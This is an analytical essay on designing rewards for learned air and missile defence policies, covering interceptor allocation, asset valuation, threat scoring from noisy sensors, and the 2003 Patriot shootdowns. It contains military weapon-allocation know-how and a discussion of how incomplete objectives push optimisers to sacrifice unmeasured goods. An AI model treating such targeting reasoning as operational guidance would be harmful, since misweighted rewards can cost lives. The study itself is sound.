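One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the defence fires. With a penalty of 2.5, the first two shots are still worth firing because they reduce expected damage by 7 and 3.5, but the third reduces it by only 2.1. The best policy therefore withholds the third shot and accepts an expected damage of 6.5. Expected damage plus penalties is then 11.5, compared with 11.9 if the defence fires all three shots.

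The charge also affects which assets the policy protects. A shot defending the asset valued at 2 can save at most 1.4, so with this charge the policy would never defend it, even with a hundred interceptors in stock. If the charge exceeds 7, the best policy never fires and loses all three assets. A flat charge is also crude because an interceptor is normally worth more when it is the last one in stock than when a hundred remain.

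A penalty for firing an interceptor would be better justified if it equalled the later damage that the interceptor could have prevented. Summers accounts for this damage by including the number of interceptors at each site in the model's state. They are not replenished, so firing now leaves fewer for later salvos. An exact solution would therefore correctly weigh firing an interceptor now against saving it, without a separate penalty.

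His approximate solutions did not always do so. In one test, Summers simulated a long conflict between a defender with accurate interceptors and an attacker with less accurate missiles. The two sites that fire in the last phase of a missile's flight started with a quarter of their usual stock. The computed policies still fired two interceptors at each incoming missile, which Summers attributes to "a lack of value placed on interceptor inventory". Out of a total asset value of 96, the average damage was about 37 with one algorithm and 36 with the other. Firing one interceptor at each missile reduced the average damage to about 30.

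The objective was sound in this case, but the approximation failed to represent what the objective implied. Summers suggests adding a feature that would let the policy switch from two interceptors to one when stocks fall to a certain level. A designer who sees a policy waste ammunition therefore has to check both the reward and the approximation before changing either.

### Raids after the episode

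Palmas's training episodes end once every drone has either hit something or been shot down. The condition of the defence at that point has no effect on the return.

Suppose that, in the three-asset example, an identical second raid may follow the first before any new ammunition arrives. A defence that fires all three shots in the first raid has none left, so a second raid would destroy every surviving asset. The defence could instead fire one shot at each of the threats to the two most valuable assets and save the third shot. If a second raid came, it would use that shot to protect the most valuable surviving asset.

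Holding the shot back raises the expected damage in the first raid from 4.4 to 6.5. It lowers the expected damage over both raids if the chance of a second raid is more than about 27%. If the second raid is certain, firing everything in the first means losing all 17 units of value. The best available plan is then to leave both lesser assets undefended and use all three shots over the two raids to defend the most valuable one, which gives an expected loss of 10.6.

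More training on single raids would only make a policy better at using up its ammunition by the end of each raid. To teach it to save some for later raids, the designer has to include those raids in the episode or give the remaining ammunition a value when the episode ends. Both options require an estimate of how likely another raid is.

### Repeated hits on the same asset

A damage sum like Palmas's penalises every hit, so it can reverse the best allocation when several threats are heading for the same place.

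Suppose three missiles are now heading for the asset valued at 10, while one is still heading for each of the other two assets. Any hit destroys an asset, and the defence has three shots as before. If each hit on the most valuable asset adds 10 to the damage sum, the first shot at each of its three missiles reduces the expected sum by 7. A policy that minimises this sum therefore fires all three shots at those missiles and leaves the other two assets undefended. But the most valuable asset survives only if all three shots succeed, which has a 34% chance, so the expected surviving value is 3.4.

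If the formula counts the loss of each asset only once, the best allocation abandons the most valuable asset instead. It assigns two shots to the threat against the asset valued at 5 and one to the threat against the asset valued at 2. The expected surviving value is then 5.95, about 73% higher. A commander might find this allocation surprising, although the asset values have not changed.

Counting a loss only once can also be wrong. Under Summers's cost formula, the defence gains nothing by stopping further missiles heading for an asset that has already been destroyed. That is sensible for an empty launcher but not for a damaged town with survivors and rescue workers in it. The designer has to decide how much harm a second or third hit does compared with the first, and a single value per asset does not capture this.

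### Later damage counts for less

Suppose the defence can prevent a loss of 9 that is about to happen or a loss of 10 due in ten seconds, but not both. With Palmas's discount factor of 0.998 and a decision every tenth of a second, the later loss counts as only 8.2. A policy that maximises the discounted return therefore prevents the loss of 9 and accepts the loss of 10.

In his simulation, the slowest drones fly at up to 10 metres per second and the fastest at up to 30. The centre of the most valuable zone is at least 155 metres from the area where the drones start. On a direct route at full speed, the fastest drones reach it in about five seconds and the slowest in about fifteen. A hit by one of the slowest therefore counts for about 18% less than the same hit by one of the fastest, a modest bias that has nothing to do with the harm done.

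Discounting can also change which assets the policy defends. In the three-asset example, suppose the threat to the most valuable asset arrives a little over 20 seconds after the other two. With the same discount factor, a second shot at that threat is then worth slightly less than a first shot at the threat to the least valuable asset. The policy returns to one shot at each threat, even though the asset values are unchanged.

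Whether this is a mistake depends on what the discount represents. In Summers's model, delaying damage has a real benefit because the conflict may end before the next salvo. In Palmas's simulation, the drones are already in the air and the attack is never called off, so a hit ten seconds from now does as much harm as a hit now. The discount there is better understood as an aid to learning. A designer can limit its influence by also reporting undiscounted damage, as Palmas does in his evaluation.

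### Goods that the reward leaves out

A damage sum does not count unused ammunition or readiness for another raid. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about what happens to such goods when an agent optimises an incomplete objective.

In their model, a state of the world consists of amounts of L different goods, s₁ to s_L, each with a lower bound, bᵢ. The person's utility, U(s), rises with each good. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with each good, so once the limit is reached, more of one good means less of at least one other. The agent's objective covers only J of the goods, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those.

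Their first theorem concerns an agent that optimises this objective completely. If the world settles into a final state, every good missing from the objective ends up at its lower bound. If a missing good were still above that bound, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a good that the objective includes. That would raise the objective, so the state could not have been the best one.

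If the reward doesn't penalise using ammunition, a policy that minimises only damage should keep firing as long as another shot reduces the expected damage at all, so the reserve falls to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be bad, because the missing goods may matter less than what the agent gains. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it must be bad. For any level of utility u, however low, complete optimisation leaves the person at or below u if the lower bound of a missing good is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind described exactly when, for every u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, compactness here means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. One way to satisfy the condition involves diminishing returns, where each good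 adds less and less utility for the resources it uses.

They illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only the first two. Utility rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from the other two. The same happens whichever two goods the objective includes. If no good can fall below zero, utility is highest, at 20, when each good is at 5, but only about 14 when everything goes into two goods.

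The theorems apply to things with no term in the reward, such as the remaining ammunition, an unlisted village or the crew's readiness for the next raid. They do not explain why the policy abandons the asset valued at 2, because that asset is included in the damage sum and the policy trades it off against other things the designer listed.

For those goods, some of the assumptions fit a defence policy well. Practically every damage sum is incomplete, and the shared limit is realistic for ammunition because an interceptor fired now cannot be fired later. The shared limit is less realistic when the sum counts a defended depot but omits the village beside it, since shooting down drones that approach the depot may protect the village too.

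Current learned policies are not well described as fully optimised. Palmas's policy allowed about 41% of the possible damage, and nobody knows how close that is to the best achievable result. Summers's policies did worse than a simple rule in some conflicts. The theorems describe the result of complete optimisation, but in the recommendation example the early stages of optimisation were beneficial.

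How much harm to expect depends mostly on how far the goods missing from the reward can fall. The second theorem implies arbitrarily large losses only if such a good can fall without limit. A stock of interceptors cannot fall below zero, and a defence with a finite number of assets can lose only a finite amount of value. An empty magazine may still be disastrous, depending on the next raid, but we cannot determine from the theorem whether it will be.

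The model also differs from missile defence in two less important ways. First, it treats goods as continuous quantities, while interceptors come in whole units, so the exchange in the proof has to be worth at least one whole shot. Second, diminishing returns hold for repeated shots at a single threat, but not for an asset facing several missiles. Diminishing returns are only one way to meet the second theorem's condition, however, so their absence does not show that the theorem fails.

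Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that must leave the goods missing from its objective unchanged. They show that if the objective matches the person's utility with those goods held fixed, every gain in the objective is a gain in utility. For ammunition, this would mean setting aside a reserve that the policy cannot use.

Another solution is to revise the objective repeatedly as the situation changes. The guarantee then requires that the agent doesn't waste resources, that the objective includes the goods that currently matter most, and that the world changes slowly enough between revisions. People can't meet the last condition by revising the objective during an attack like Palmas's, because the first drones can arrive within about five seconds. They could still revise it between attacks, but only if someone has recorded what happened to the goods that the reward didn't measure.

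## Where do the values of defended assets come from?

In most simulations, researchers choose the asset values themselves. A commander who wanted to use a learned policy would need a better source. Armed forces have a procedure for deciding what to defend, but it produces a ranked list, which contains less information than a reward function needs.

### Critical and defended asset lists

In the United States, the staff of a joint force, which combines units from several services, draws up a critical asset list for each phase of an operation. Subordinate commands nominate candidates such as ports, air bases, command posts and population centres. The available defences usually cannot cover every asset on the list. The air defence commander allocates them, and the assets that receive some protection make up the defended asset list.

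The U.S. Army's manual on air and missile defence (2020) gives three criteria for ranking candidate assets. Criticality is how much the mission depends on the asset. Vulnerability covers how easily an attack would damage it and how long it would take to repair or replace. Threat covers how likely the enemy is to observe or attack it, and with which weapons and in what numbers.

The joint commander also sets a level of protection for each asset. Against ballistic missiles, the levels run from 0, which means no active defence, to 4, which means a nearly leak-proof defence with two layers of interceptors. Each level expresses how likely the asset should be to escape serious damage. Because a level is a requirement for a single asset, it doesn't specify how much of that asset's safety the commander would give up to protect another. A commander who assigns level 0 accepts the risk openly, whereas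 a trained policy can leave an asset undefended without anyone having decided that it should.

The rankings change during a campaign. The U.S. Army manual gives the example of a force that has just arrived and depends on a few points of entry. Each entry point is very important at first, but less so once others have opened. Commanders may also revise the list when interceptors run low. A policy trained with one fixed set of values would keep the old priorities until someone retrained it, unless the values were one of its inputs.

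Official lists can also be wrong. The DoD Inspector General's *Better Procedures and Oversight Needed* (2013) examined whether the US Department of Defense had accurate lists of "task critical assets", ranked by established criteria, and concluded that the department needed better procedures to identify and prioritise them. Those lists are part of an infrastructure protection programme, so the finding doesn't show that air defence lists have the same faults.

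### From a ranking to exchange rates

An attachment to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) describes ways to judge the relative worth of targets to attack. It begins with one of the easiest, the ordinal scale, which ranks targets without measuring the gaps between them. A reward that sums weighted damage depends on those gaps, because the values set how much damage to one asset counts as equal to a given amount of damage to another.

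The earlier example of three assets, three threats and shots that succeed 70% of the time shows that a ranking of assets does not always determine the best use of shots. The three sets of invented values below all rank the assets in the same order. Under each set, the best use of three shots is two for the first asset, one for the second and none for the third, but the best use of a fourth shot depends on which set is used.

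| Values of the three assets | Best use of a fourth shot |
|---|---|
| 10, 5 and 2 | Defend the third asset |
| 10, 9 and 1 | Fire again for the second asset |
| 10, 1 and 0.5 | Fire again for the first asset |

A commander who approved the allocation of three shots would not have approved any particular one of these sets of values, because the differences between them would appear only when the supply of interceptors changed.

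The values sometimes come from an official scoring table. *MIL-HDBK-1013/12*, a US military handbook, has one for how critical an asset is to its user's mission. An asset scores 0 if the impact of losing it would be negligible, 2 if moderate, and 5 if the loss "cannot be tolerated". These scores may work well for sorting assets into groups, but if a designer copied them into a reward, three moderate losses would total 6 and count as worse than one intolerable loss. A neighbouring school that contributed nothing to the mission would score 0, so the policy would earn no reward for defending it.

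Using combined priority scores as asset values can also count the threat twice. Suppose losing a depot would be exactly as bad as losing a radar, but the enemy is twice as likely to attack the depot. A planner deciding where to station a battery might reasonably give the depot a priority of 10 and the radar 5. But if the simulator already sends twice as many missiles at the depot, using those scores as values gives the depot too much weight. With one missile heading for each asset and one shot left, saving either would be equally good, yet the policy would always save the depot.

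The same goes for an asset's hardness if the simulator already models how much damage a hit does. Repair time does belong in the value, because it affects how bad a given amount of damage is. A designer who starts from a defended asset list therefore has to separate the reasons behind the ranking and keep only those that concern the harm done by a hit.

### Asking people for numbers

The simplest way to get values is to average several experts' scores for each asset, but the average can hide important disagreements. If one officer scores two assets at 10 and 2 and another scores them at 2 and 10, both assets average 6, and the policy treats them as equally valuable although neither officer does.

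In pairwise comparison, people judge two assets at a time. In the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used version developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, they rate how much more important one asset is than another on a scale from 1 to 9, and weights are calculated from their answers. People answer more questions than the weights require, which makes it possible to detect inconsistencies. Someone who rates A five times as important as B, and B three times as important as C, should rate A fifteen times as important as C, but the scale stops at 9, so some of the inconsistency may come from the method. People can also answer consistently without intending "five times as important" to mean that one A is worth five Bs.

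In swing weighting, people imagine that everything has gone as badly as it could, and choose the one improvement they would make first. That improvement gets 100 points, and they score the others relative to it. For defended assets, they might choose which of several destroyed sites they would most like to have back intact. If the reward penalizes each hit separately, they should be asked about preventing one hit instead, because restoring a site that took ten hits is a much bigger improvement than preventing one hit.

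A well-known error in setting priorities is to ask how important something is without saying how much of it is at stake. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, called it the most common critical mistake. Suppose a reward has two terms, one for casualties and one for runway closure, each measured as a share of the worst possible result. A panel calls casualties twice as important as runway closure, so the designer sets the weights at two thirds and one third. If the worst attack would cause 10 casualties and close the runway for 30 days, one casualty counts as much as 6 days of closure. If the designer later adds attacks that could cause 100 casualties but keeps the same weights, one casualty counts as much as 0.6 days of closure.

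Each casualty now counts for a tenth as much, although the panel hasn't changed its mind. Asking the panel again may not fully correct this. In experiments published in 1993, von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their importance weights too little when the range of outcomes changed. Someone should therefore calculate how much each unit of harm reduces the final reward and show the panel that figure.

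### The indifference test

Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed a direct check of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They imagine a car that can stay where it is, complete its trip or crash on the way. For a given reward function, they look for the crash probability p at which setting off is exactly as good as staying put:

(1 − p) · G(trip completed) + p · G(crash) = G(staying put)

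Here G is the return for each outcome. At any lower probability of a crash, setting off has the higher expected return. Knox and colleagues converted this probability into a distance driven per collision to compare it with human driving. Under the published reward functions they could test this way, driving had the higher expected return even at crash rates far above their estimate for drunk teenage drivers in the United States. The designers are very unlikely to have wanted this, but it is hard to see from a list of penalties.

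The calculation is even simpler for two defended assets. Suppose that a hospital has a value of 10 and a depot has a value of 2, and that the defence can either let the depot be destroyed or save it by taking a chance p of losing the hospital. The two choices are equally good when

p · 10 = 2

so p is 20%. A policy trained on these values should put the hospital at a 19% risk of destruction to save the depot. If the commander would accept a risk of no more than 5%, the hospital has to be worth 20 times as much as the depot, or 40 if the depot stays at 2.

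The designer can also ask how many depots the commander would give up to save the hospital for certain. If the answer is five, it conflicts with the answer about risk, because five depots imply a ratio of 5 and a 5% risk implies a ratio of 20. The commander may have answered carelessly, but they may also be unwilling to gamble with a hospital, or think that losing a fifth depot would be much worse than losing the first. In either of the last two cases, no pair of values will fit both answers, because the commander's preferences don't match a sum of expected losses.

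Accident statistics give some record of the risks that drivers accept, but there is no similar record of the risks that commanders accept when they weigh a hospital against a depot. The test can therefore show whether a reward matches someone's judgement, but not whether that judgement is sound.

### Guns on merchant ships

Getting the ratios right doesn't help if the reward counts the wrong kind of event. Philip Morse and George Kimball, who did operations research for the US Navy during the Second World War, give an example in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951). Britain had put anti-aircraft guns and crews on merchant ships in the Mediterranean at considerable expense, and they were also wanted elsewhere. The guns shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4% of attacks, so they looked like a poor investment.

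But the guns were there to protect the ships. When analysts compared the ships' losses, they found the following:

| | Ships that fired | Ships that did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs that hit | 8% | 13% |
| Attacked ships that sank | 10% | 25% |

Firing was therefore associated with about 15 fewer sinkings per hundred ships attacked, several times the number of aircraft shot down. Gunfire probably reduced sinkings by spoiling the attackers' aim. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and ships that failed to fire may have been easier targets for other reasons, such as being caught by surprise. Even so, the figures were good evidence against removing the guns, whereas the count of aircraft shot down had suggested removing them.

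A learned policy could make the same mistake. If it received a reward for each aircraft destroyed and a penalty for each burst of fire, it might learn not to fire at all. Rewarding the survival of the ships would remove that incentive only if the simulator included the effect of gunfire on the attackers' aim. In Palmas's simulation, each drone follows a route fixed in advance, so an effector can protect a zone only by destroying the drone. A policy trained there could not learn that fire can protect a target even when it misses, however the reward was changed.

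### What an asset is worth later

The harm done by hitting an air base depends largely on how the base would have been used afterwards. A simulated attack that lasts a minute ends before any of that use, so the value assigned to the base has to represent its importance to the rest of the campaign.

Giving each asset a single value misrepresents losses when one asset can replace another. Suppose that either of two ports could handle all of a force's supplies. Losing one would be an inconvenience, with a loss of 1, and losing both would be a loss of 20. If the designer gives each port a value of 10, the total is right for losing both but ten times too high for losing one. A policy trained on these values would be indifferent between certainly losing one port and a 50% chance of losing both, because each has an expected loss of 10. The true expected losses are 1 and 10.

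The U.S. Army manual's criteria include whether an asset can be replicated elsewhere, so planners already consider this when they draw up the list. The designer would need to keep that information in the reward, for example by penalizing lost port capacity instead of each lost port.

### Civilians

Population centres can appear on a critical asset list alongside ports and air bases. Planners may also add places whose loss would damage a coalition or give the enemy a propaganda victory. These reasons for defending civilians measure harm to them by its effect on the campaign, so two towns with the same population could receive very different priorities. A designer who wants people to count equally has to include expected deaths and injuries as a separate term in the reward.

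Such a term should depend on who is present at the time. A school may hold hundreds of people at noon and none at midnight, which a fixed value for the building cannot express. The term should also count people outside the defended assets, since debris from a successful interception can fall on them.

*Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (Maathuis, 2026) avoids assigning a value to each injury or death. It concerns the legal rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule applies to decisions to attack, but a defence designer would face a similar problem of comparing civilian harm with military value.

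Maathuis describes each simulated attack by the severity of injuries and deaths, whether objects are damaged, and the size of the military advantage. This gives 54 possible cases. The policy labels each one proportional or disproportional and receives +10 if the label matches a rule written beforehand, or −10 if it doesn't. In a second version, psychological harm also counts towards the severity of injuries.

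One of the two learning algorithms matched the rule in every case, in both versions. The other was right in 44% of cases in the first version and 41% in the second, but its training reward in the first version settled at an average total of +48. With equal rewards and penalties and evenly sampled cases, a policy that is wrong more often than right should have a negative total, so the +48 is hard to reconcile with the 44%.

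The perfect score shows that the algorithm can learn a fixed rule for 54 cases, which a lookup table could also store. The algorithm scored 100% whether or not the rule counted psychological harm, so the score can't be used to decide whether such harm should count. Whoever wrote the rule and set the boundaries between low, medium and high severity made all the value judgements.

### Lives and response times

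Research on medical evacuation has had to put numbers on people's lives more directly. Keneally, Robbins and Lunday (2016) modelled the dispatch of US Army evacuation helicopters in scenarios based on Afghanistan, using a Markov decision process like those described earlier for air defence. The reward for answering a call depends on the number of casualties, their priority classes (urgent, priority or routine in the US military), and where the helicopter and the casualties are.

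The reward uses distance as a proxy for how long a casualty waits and priority class as a proxy for how much the wait matters, but it doesn't measure survival. It also needs relative weights for the classes, because a helicopter sent to several routine casualties may be unavailable when an urgent call comes in. In a similar model, Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday (2018) found that policies that accounted for priority and the locations of busy helicopters performed better than simpler rules. However, they measured performance with the model's own reward, so the result doesn't establish how many more people would survive.

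Many civilian ambulance services use the share of calls they reach within a fixed time as a substitute for patient survival. This share is easy to measure, but it excludes patients reached just after the limit and counts a very early arrival the same as one just within the limit. McLay and Mayorga (2010) used data from Hanover County, Virginia, to work out where ambulances should wait under different time limits, then compared the resulting survival rates with those from a model that maximised survival directly.

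Response-time limits of seven or eight minutes led to locations that also maximised survival, while limits of nine or ten minutes gave more equal results between areas, with better survival in the countryside. Response time can therefore be a good proxy for survival, but the choice of limit affects who benefits. These results are for one county's roads and patients, so a military service would have to repeat the comparison with its own distances and injuries.

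An air defence designer could use the same method by training one policy on the convenient measure and another on estimated casualties, then comparing the casualties under both. The casualty estimates would come from a model, so the comparison would be only as good as that model.

### Varying the values in simulation

Summers varied the values of two defended assets in simulated missile-defence experiments at the Air Force Institute of Technology. He tried all four combinations of 24 and 48 with different conflict lengths and weapon qualities, for a total of 32 test cases. For both of his learning algorithms, conflict length and weapon quality had large effects on average damage, but neither asset's value had a statistically significant effect.

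This is weak evidence that asset values don't matter. Doubling both values leaves their ratio unchanged, so 24 and 24 express the same objective as 48 and 48. The experiment compared three distinct objectives, and neither asset was ever worth more than twice the other. The assets also shared few interceptors, because only one site could fire at missiles heading for either asset. Each of the other two sites could defend only its own asset.

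The damage figures also look inconsistent with the stated asset values. Under the rule of firing one interceptor at each missile, average damage is 7.55 whether both assets are worth 24 or 48. If damage is weighted by value, it should double when both values double, because the firing rule is fixed. Either Summers rescaled the results or the simulation did not apply the values as described. The same doubt applies to his test with depleted stocks. The simple rule still did better there, but the damage figures may not be out of a total value of 96.

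Even if the scale were clear, average damage would also be the wrong measure for this question, because a change in values might move protection from one asset to the other and leave the total almost the same. A better experiment would use ratios much larger than two, make the assets compete for the same interceptors, and report the damage to each asset separately.

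## How are threats estimated, and what happens when the estimate is wrong?

The harm done by a hit depends on the attacking weapon as well as the asset. People can set asset values before an attack, but the defence has to estimate the threats while they are in the air, from sensor data that contains errors. *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) defines threat evaluation as assigning threat values to detected targets according to their inferred capability and intent to damage defended assets. Weapon allocation uses those values, so an error in them can send an interceptor to the wrong target.

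### From sensor readings to a threat score

Successive position readings give an object's speed and heading. The defence can use these to calculate the closest point of approach, which is how near the object will come to an asset if it keeps its course and speed. Suppose a drone is 3,000 metres east and 400 metres north of a depot and is flying due west at 50 metres per second. On that course, it will pass 400 metres from the depot in 60 seconds. A turn of about 8 degrees would take it straight to the depot, so the predicted 400-metre miss is only weak evidence that it is going somewhere else.

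Even a drone's speed takes time to estimate accurately. In Palmas's drone simulation, the position readings for small drones have a standard error of 0.75 metres, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. If the errors are independent, a speed calculated from two successive readings is typically wrong by about 10 metres per second along each axis, which is as large as the speed difference between slow and medium drones. Using readings a second apart reduces the error to about 1 metre per second. The policy's network therefore receives several past positions at once.

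The defence also has to guess what type of object it is tracking and what payload it carries. One way to combine everything into a single score is to add up points for speed, closeness and so on. Another is to estimate the expected harm:

Σₖ P(object hits asset k) · e · vₖ

where e is the object's expected explosive power and vₖ is the asset's value. This score has the same units as a damage-based reward, which a sum of points does not. It leaves out urgency, however. A dangerous drone that is a minute away can wait, while a lesser one that is two seconds away cannot. If a designer mixes urgency and harm into one number, the policy can't separate them again. Palmas's network avoids this problem because it receives positions and payload estimates separately.

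A single score also hides how certain the estimate is. An expected power of 2 could mean that a drone certainly carries a medium payload, or that it is equally likely to carry a low or a high one. For a single immediate shot, the expected damage is the same in both cases, but in the second it might be worth waiting for another sensor reading. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence research report, favours a method that represents uncertainty and ignorance explicitly. According to the report, this method should produce more realistic priorities but requires much more complex mathematics.

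A target's intent is harder to measure than its speed. *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, a thesis on threat evaluation and weapon allocation, calls inferring whether a target is hostile "far from a trivial task". Roux and van Vuuren (2007) write in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* that human operators usually share such work with computerised aids, under severe stress. Palmas's policy does not have to infer intent, because every target in his simulation is hostile.

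### What a "high" payload reading means

Palmas publishes how often the simulated sensor confuses one payload class with another.

| True payload | Share of drones | Labelled low | Labelled medium | Labelled high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The sensor recognises 70% of the high-payload drones, but most of the drones it labels high have a low or medium payload. Out of 100 drones, it would on average label 22 as high, of which 6 have a low payload, 9 a medium one and 7 a high one. The same calculation for each label gives the following figures, with low, medium and high power counted as 1, 2 and 3.

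| Label | Truly low | Truly medium | Truly high | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 83% | 16% | 2% | 1.19 |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.80 |
| High | 27% | 41% | 32% | 2.05 |

A drone labelled high is therefore about 1.7 times as dangerous as one labelled low, not three times. This can change which drone the defence should stop. Suppose one drone is labelled high and heading for the zone valued at 5, while another is labelled low and heading for the zone valued at 10. Going by the labels, the damage would be 15 and 10, so the defence would stop the first drone. The average damage is actually 10.2 and 11.9, so it should stop the second.

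A learned policy can learn these averages in training, without anyone entering them. The simulator calculates the damage from each drone's true payload, whatever the sensor reported. Over many episodes, drones labelled high that get through do damage averaging about 2.05 times the zone's value, and training adjusts the policy to match. Palmas doesn't report how strongly his trained policy responds to each label, so we don't know how closely it matched these averages.

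If the hand-written comparison rule takes its payload scores from the sensor's labels, it exaggerates the differences between drones. Part of the learned policy's advantage would then come from adapting to the sensor rather than from better planning. A simple way to measure that part would be to give the rule the corrected averages.

The policy may also be missing useful information. Palmas gives it past positions but not past payload labels, and he doesn't say whether the sensor produces a new label at every step. If it does, and the errors are independent, two high labels in a row would raise the chance of a high payload from 32% to 60%.

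### Errors in the observation and errors in the reward

Training can compensate for the sensor's mistakes because the reward depends on the true payloads. If the simulator calculated damage from the labels instead, a hit by a drone labelled high would always count as 3. In the example above, the policy would learn to stop the drone heading for the zone valued at 5, allowing about 16% more damage than necessary. Further training would only make it do this more consistently. An evaluation based on the same labels would not reveal the problem, because it would record a loss of 10 for this choice and 15 for the alternative.

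This mistake is easy to avoid in a simulator, which always has the true payloads, but it would be harder to avoid when training on records of real attacks. If an interceptor destroys a drone in the air, investigators may never find out what it was carrying, and the sensor's label may be the only figure they have.

### Rewarding the chance of a hit

Luck can also make a reward misleading. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) trained two simulated fighter aircraft to fight a third, to produce better computer-controlled opponents and allies for pilots in training. The side that scored the first missile hit won. A good tactic could therefore earn nothing because a missile happened to miss, and a poor one could earn the full reward from a lucky hit. Averaging over many repetitions of the same tactic would remove the effect of luck,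 but Toubman and colleagues considered that this would take too much computation.

They instead based the reward on each missile's probability of kill, the chance that it destroys its target. In their simulation this fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 80 kilometres of missile flight. During training with this reward, the missiles did no damage, so the encounter continued after one reached its target. The reward for the nth missile to arrive was

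rₙ = pₙ · (1 − r₁ − r₂ − … − rₙ₋₁)

where pₙ is its probability of kill and the sum includes missiles from both sides. In an example from Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, the first missile has a 10% chance and earns 0.1, which leaves 0.9. The second has an 80% chance and earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

That 0.72 is also the probability that the first missile misses and the second hits. In general, each missile's reward is its probability of scoring the first hit. A team's total reward is therefore its chance of winning, given the missiles that both sides fired. On average, this total equals the simpler reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but it doesn't depend on whether particular missiles hit.

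The aircraft learned by dynamic scripting, a method that assembles tactics from ready-made rules and uses the reward to adjust how likely each rule is to be used again. Toubman and colleagues tested three rewards against four enemy tactics, with 150 training runs for each combination. Once performance had levelled off, the teams trained on the probability of kill did 11% to 15% better than those trained on wins and losses, and 10% to 19% better than those whose reward combined winning with the time taken and the missiles used.

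Toubman later repeated the comparison with a different probability curve. The average win rate was 71.5% with the new reward and 63.5% with the win-or-lose reward, but learning was not significantly faster.

Removing luck may not explain all of that later gain. In Toubman's thesis, a reward of 1 raises the weights of the rules used by 50 points, a reward of 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and a reward of 0 lowers them by only 25. A tactic that wins 40% of the time therefore gains 5 points per encounter on average with the win-or-lose reward, but would lose 10 with a steady reward of 0.4. The new reward therefore also raised the standard for reinforcement, from winning about a third of the time to winning about half. A test with equal adjustments for wins and losses would separate the two effects.

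The new reward also depends on the probabilities being right. For a missile that has flown 60 kilometres, the 2015 model gives a 25% chance of a kill, while the later curve gives about 92%. If a designer used the later curve for missiles that followed the 2015 model, the policy would receive a reward of about 0.92 for a shot that succeeds a quarter of the time. A reward based on actual hits would average 0.25 for the same shot. More training averages out chance variation in outcomes, but it cannot correct a wrong probability in the reward.

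Neither experiment could have revealed such an error, because the same curve determined both the reward and who won. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that their model was highly abstracted and leave noisy data for further research. The reward that Merkulov and colleagues used, described earlier, has the same weakness.

### When the mix of threats changes

Even with a correct reward, a policy learns what a sensor label means only for the attacks it trains on. Suppose 90% of the drones in a real attack have low payloads, 8% medium and 2% high, and the sensor's error rates are unchanged. Only 11% of the drones labelled high would then actually have high payloads. Drones labelled high would have an average power of 1.41 instead of 2.05, and those labelled low would average 1.04.

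Suppose two drones are heading for the same zone and the defence must choose which to fire at. It has a 50% chance of stopping the one labelled high and an 80% chance of stopping the one labelled low. With the training mix, firing at the drone labelled high prevents slightly more expected damage. With the new mix, firing at the drone labelled low is better, and a policy that kept its old priorities would prevent about 15% less expected damage with that shot.

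In principle, a policy could detect the change by counting labels. Among fifty drones, the sensor would label about 11 as high with the training mix and about 6 with the new one. But if every training attack uses the same mix, the count varies only by chance during training, and the policy has nothing to gain from responding to it.

Links between features can change too. Palmas lists separate frequencies for speed, size and payload, and describes no connection between them. If the simulator draws each feature independently, the policy will learn that a drone's speed is unrelated to its payload, which would be wrong if heavily loaded drones fly more slowly.

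### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes how US Army Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. The Patriot system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. It classified objects with programmed rules, not a learned policy.

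The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, its flight profile matched the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

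Patriot also sent the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft normally answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

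The American investigation emphasised the missing transponder reply more than the British inquiry did. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports its finding that a transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry also counted the transponder fault as a cause, but listed it alongside the classification criteria, the crew's training, poor communications and several other factors. Repairing transponders would not have narrowed the broad classification criteria, which would still have applied to other aircraft that failed to reply.

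In the F/A-18 case, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Having several people check a classification does little to prevent errors if they all rely on the same mistaken information.

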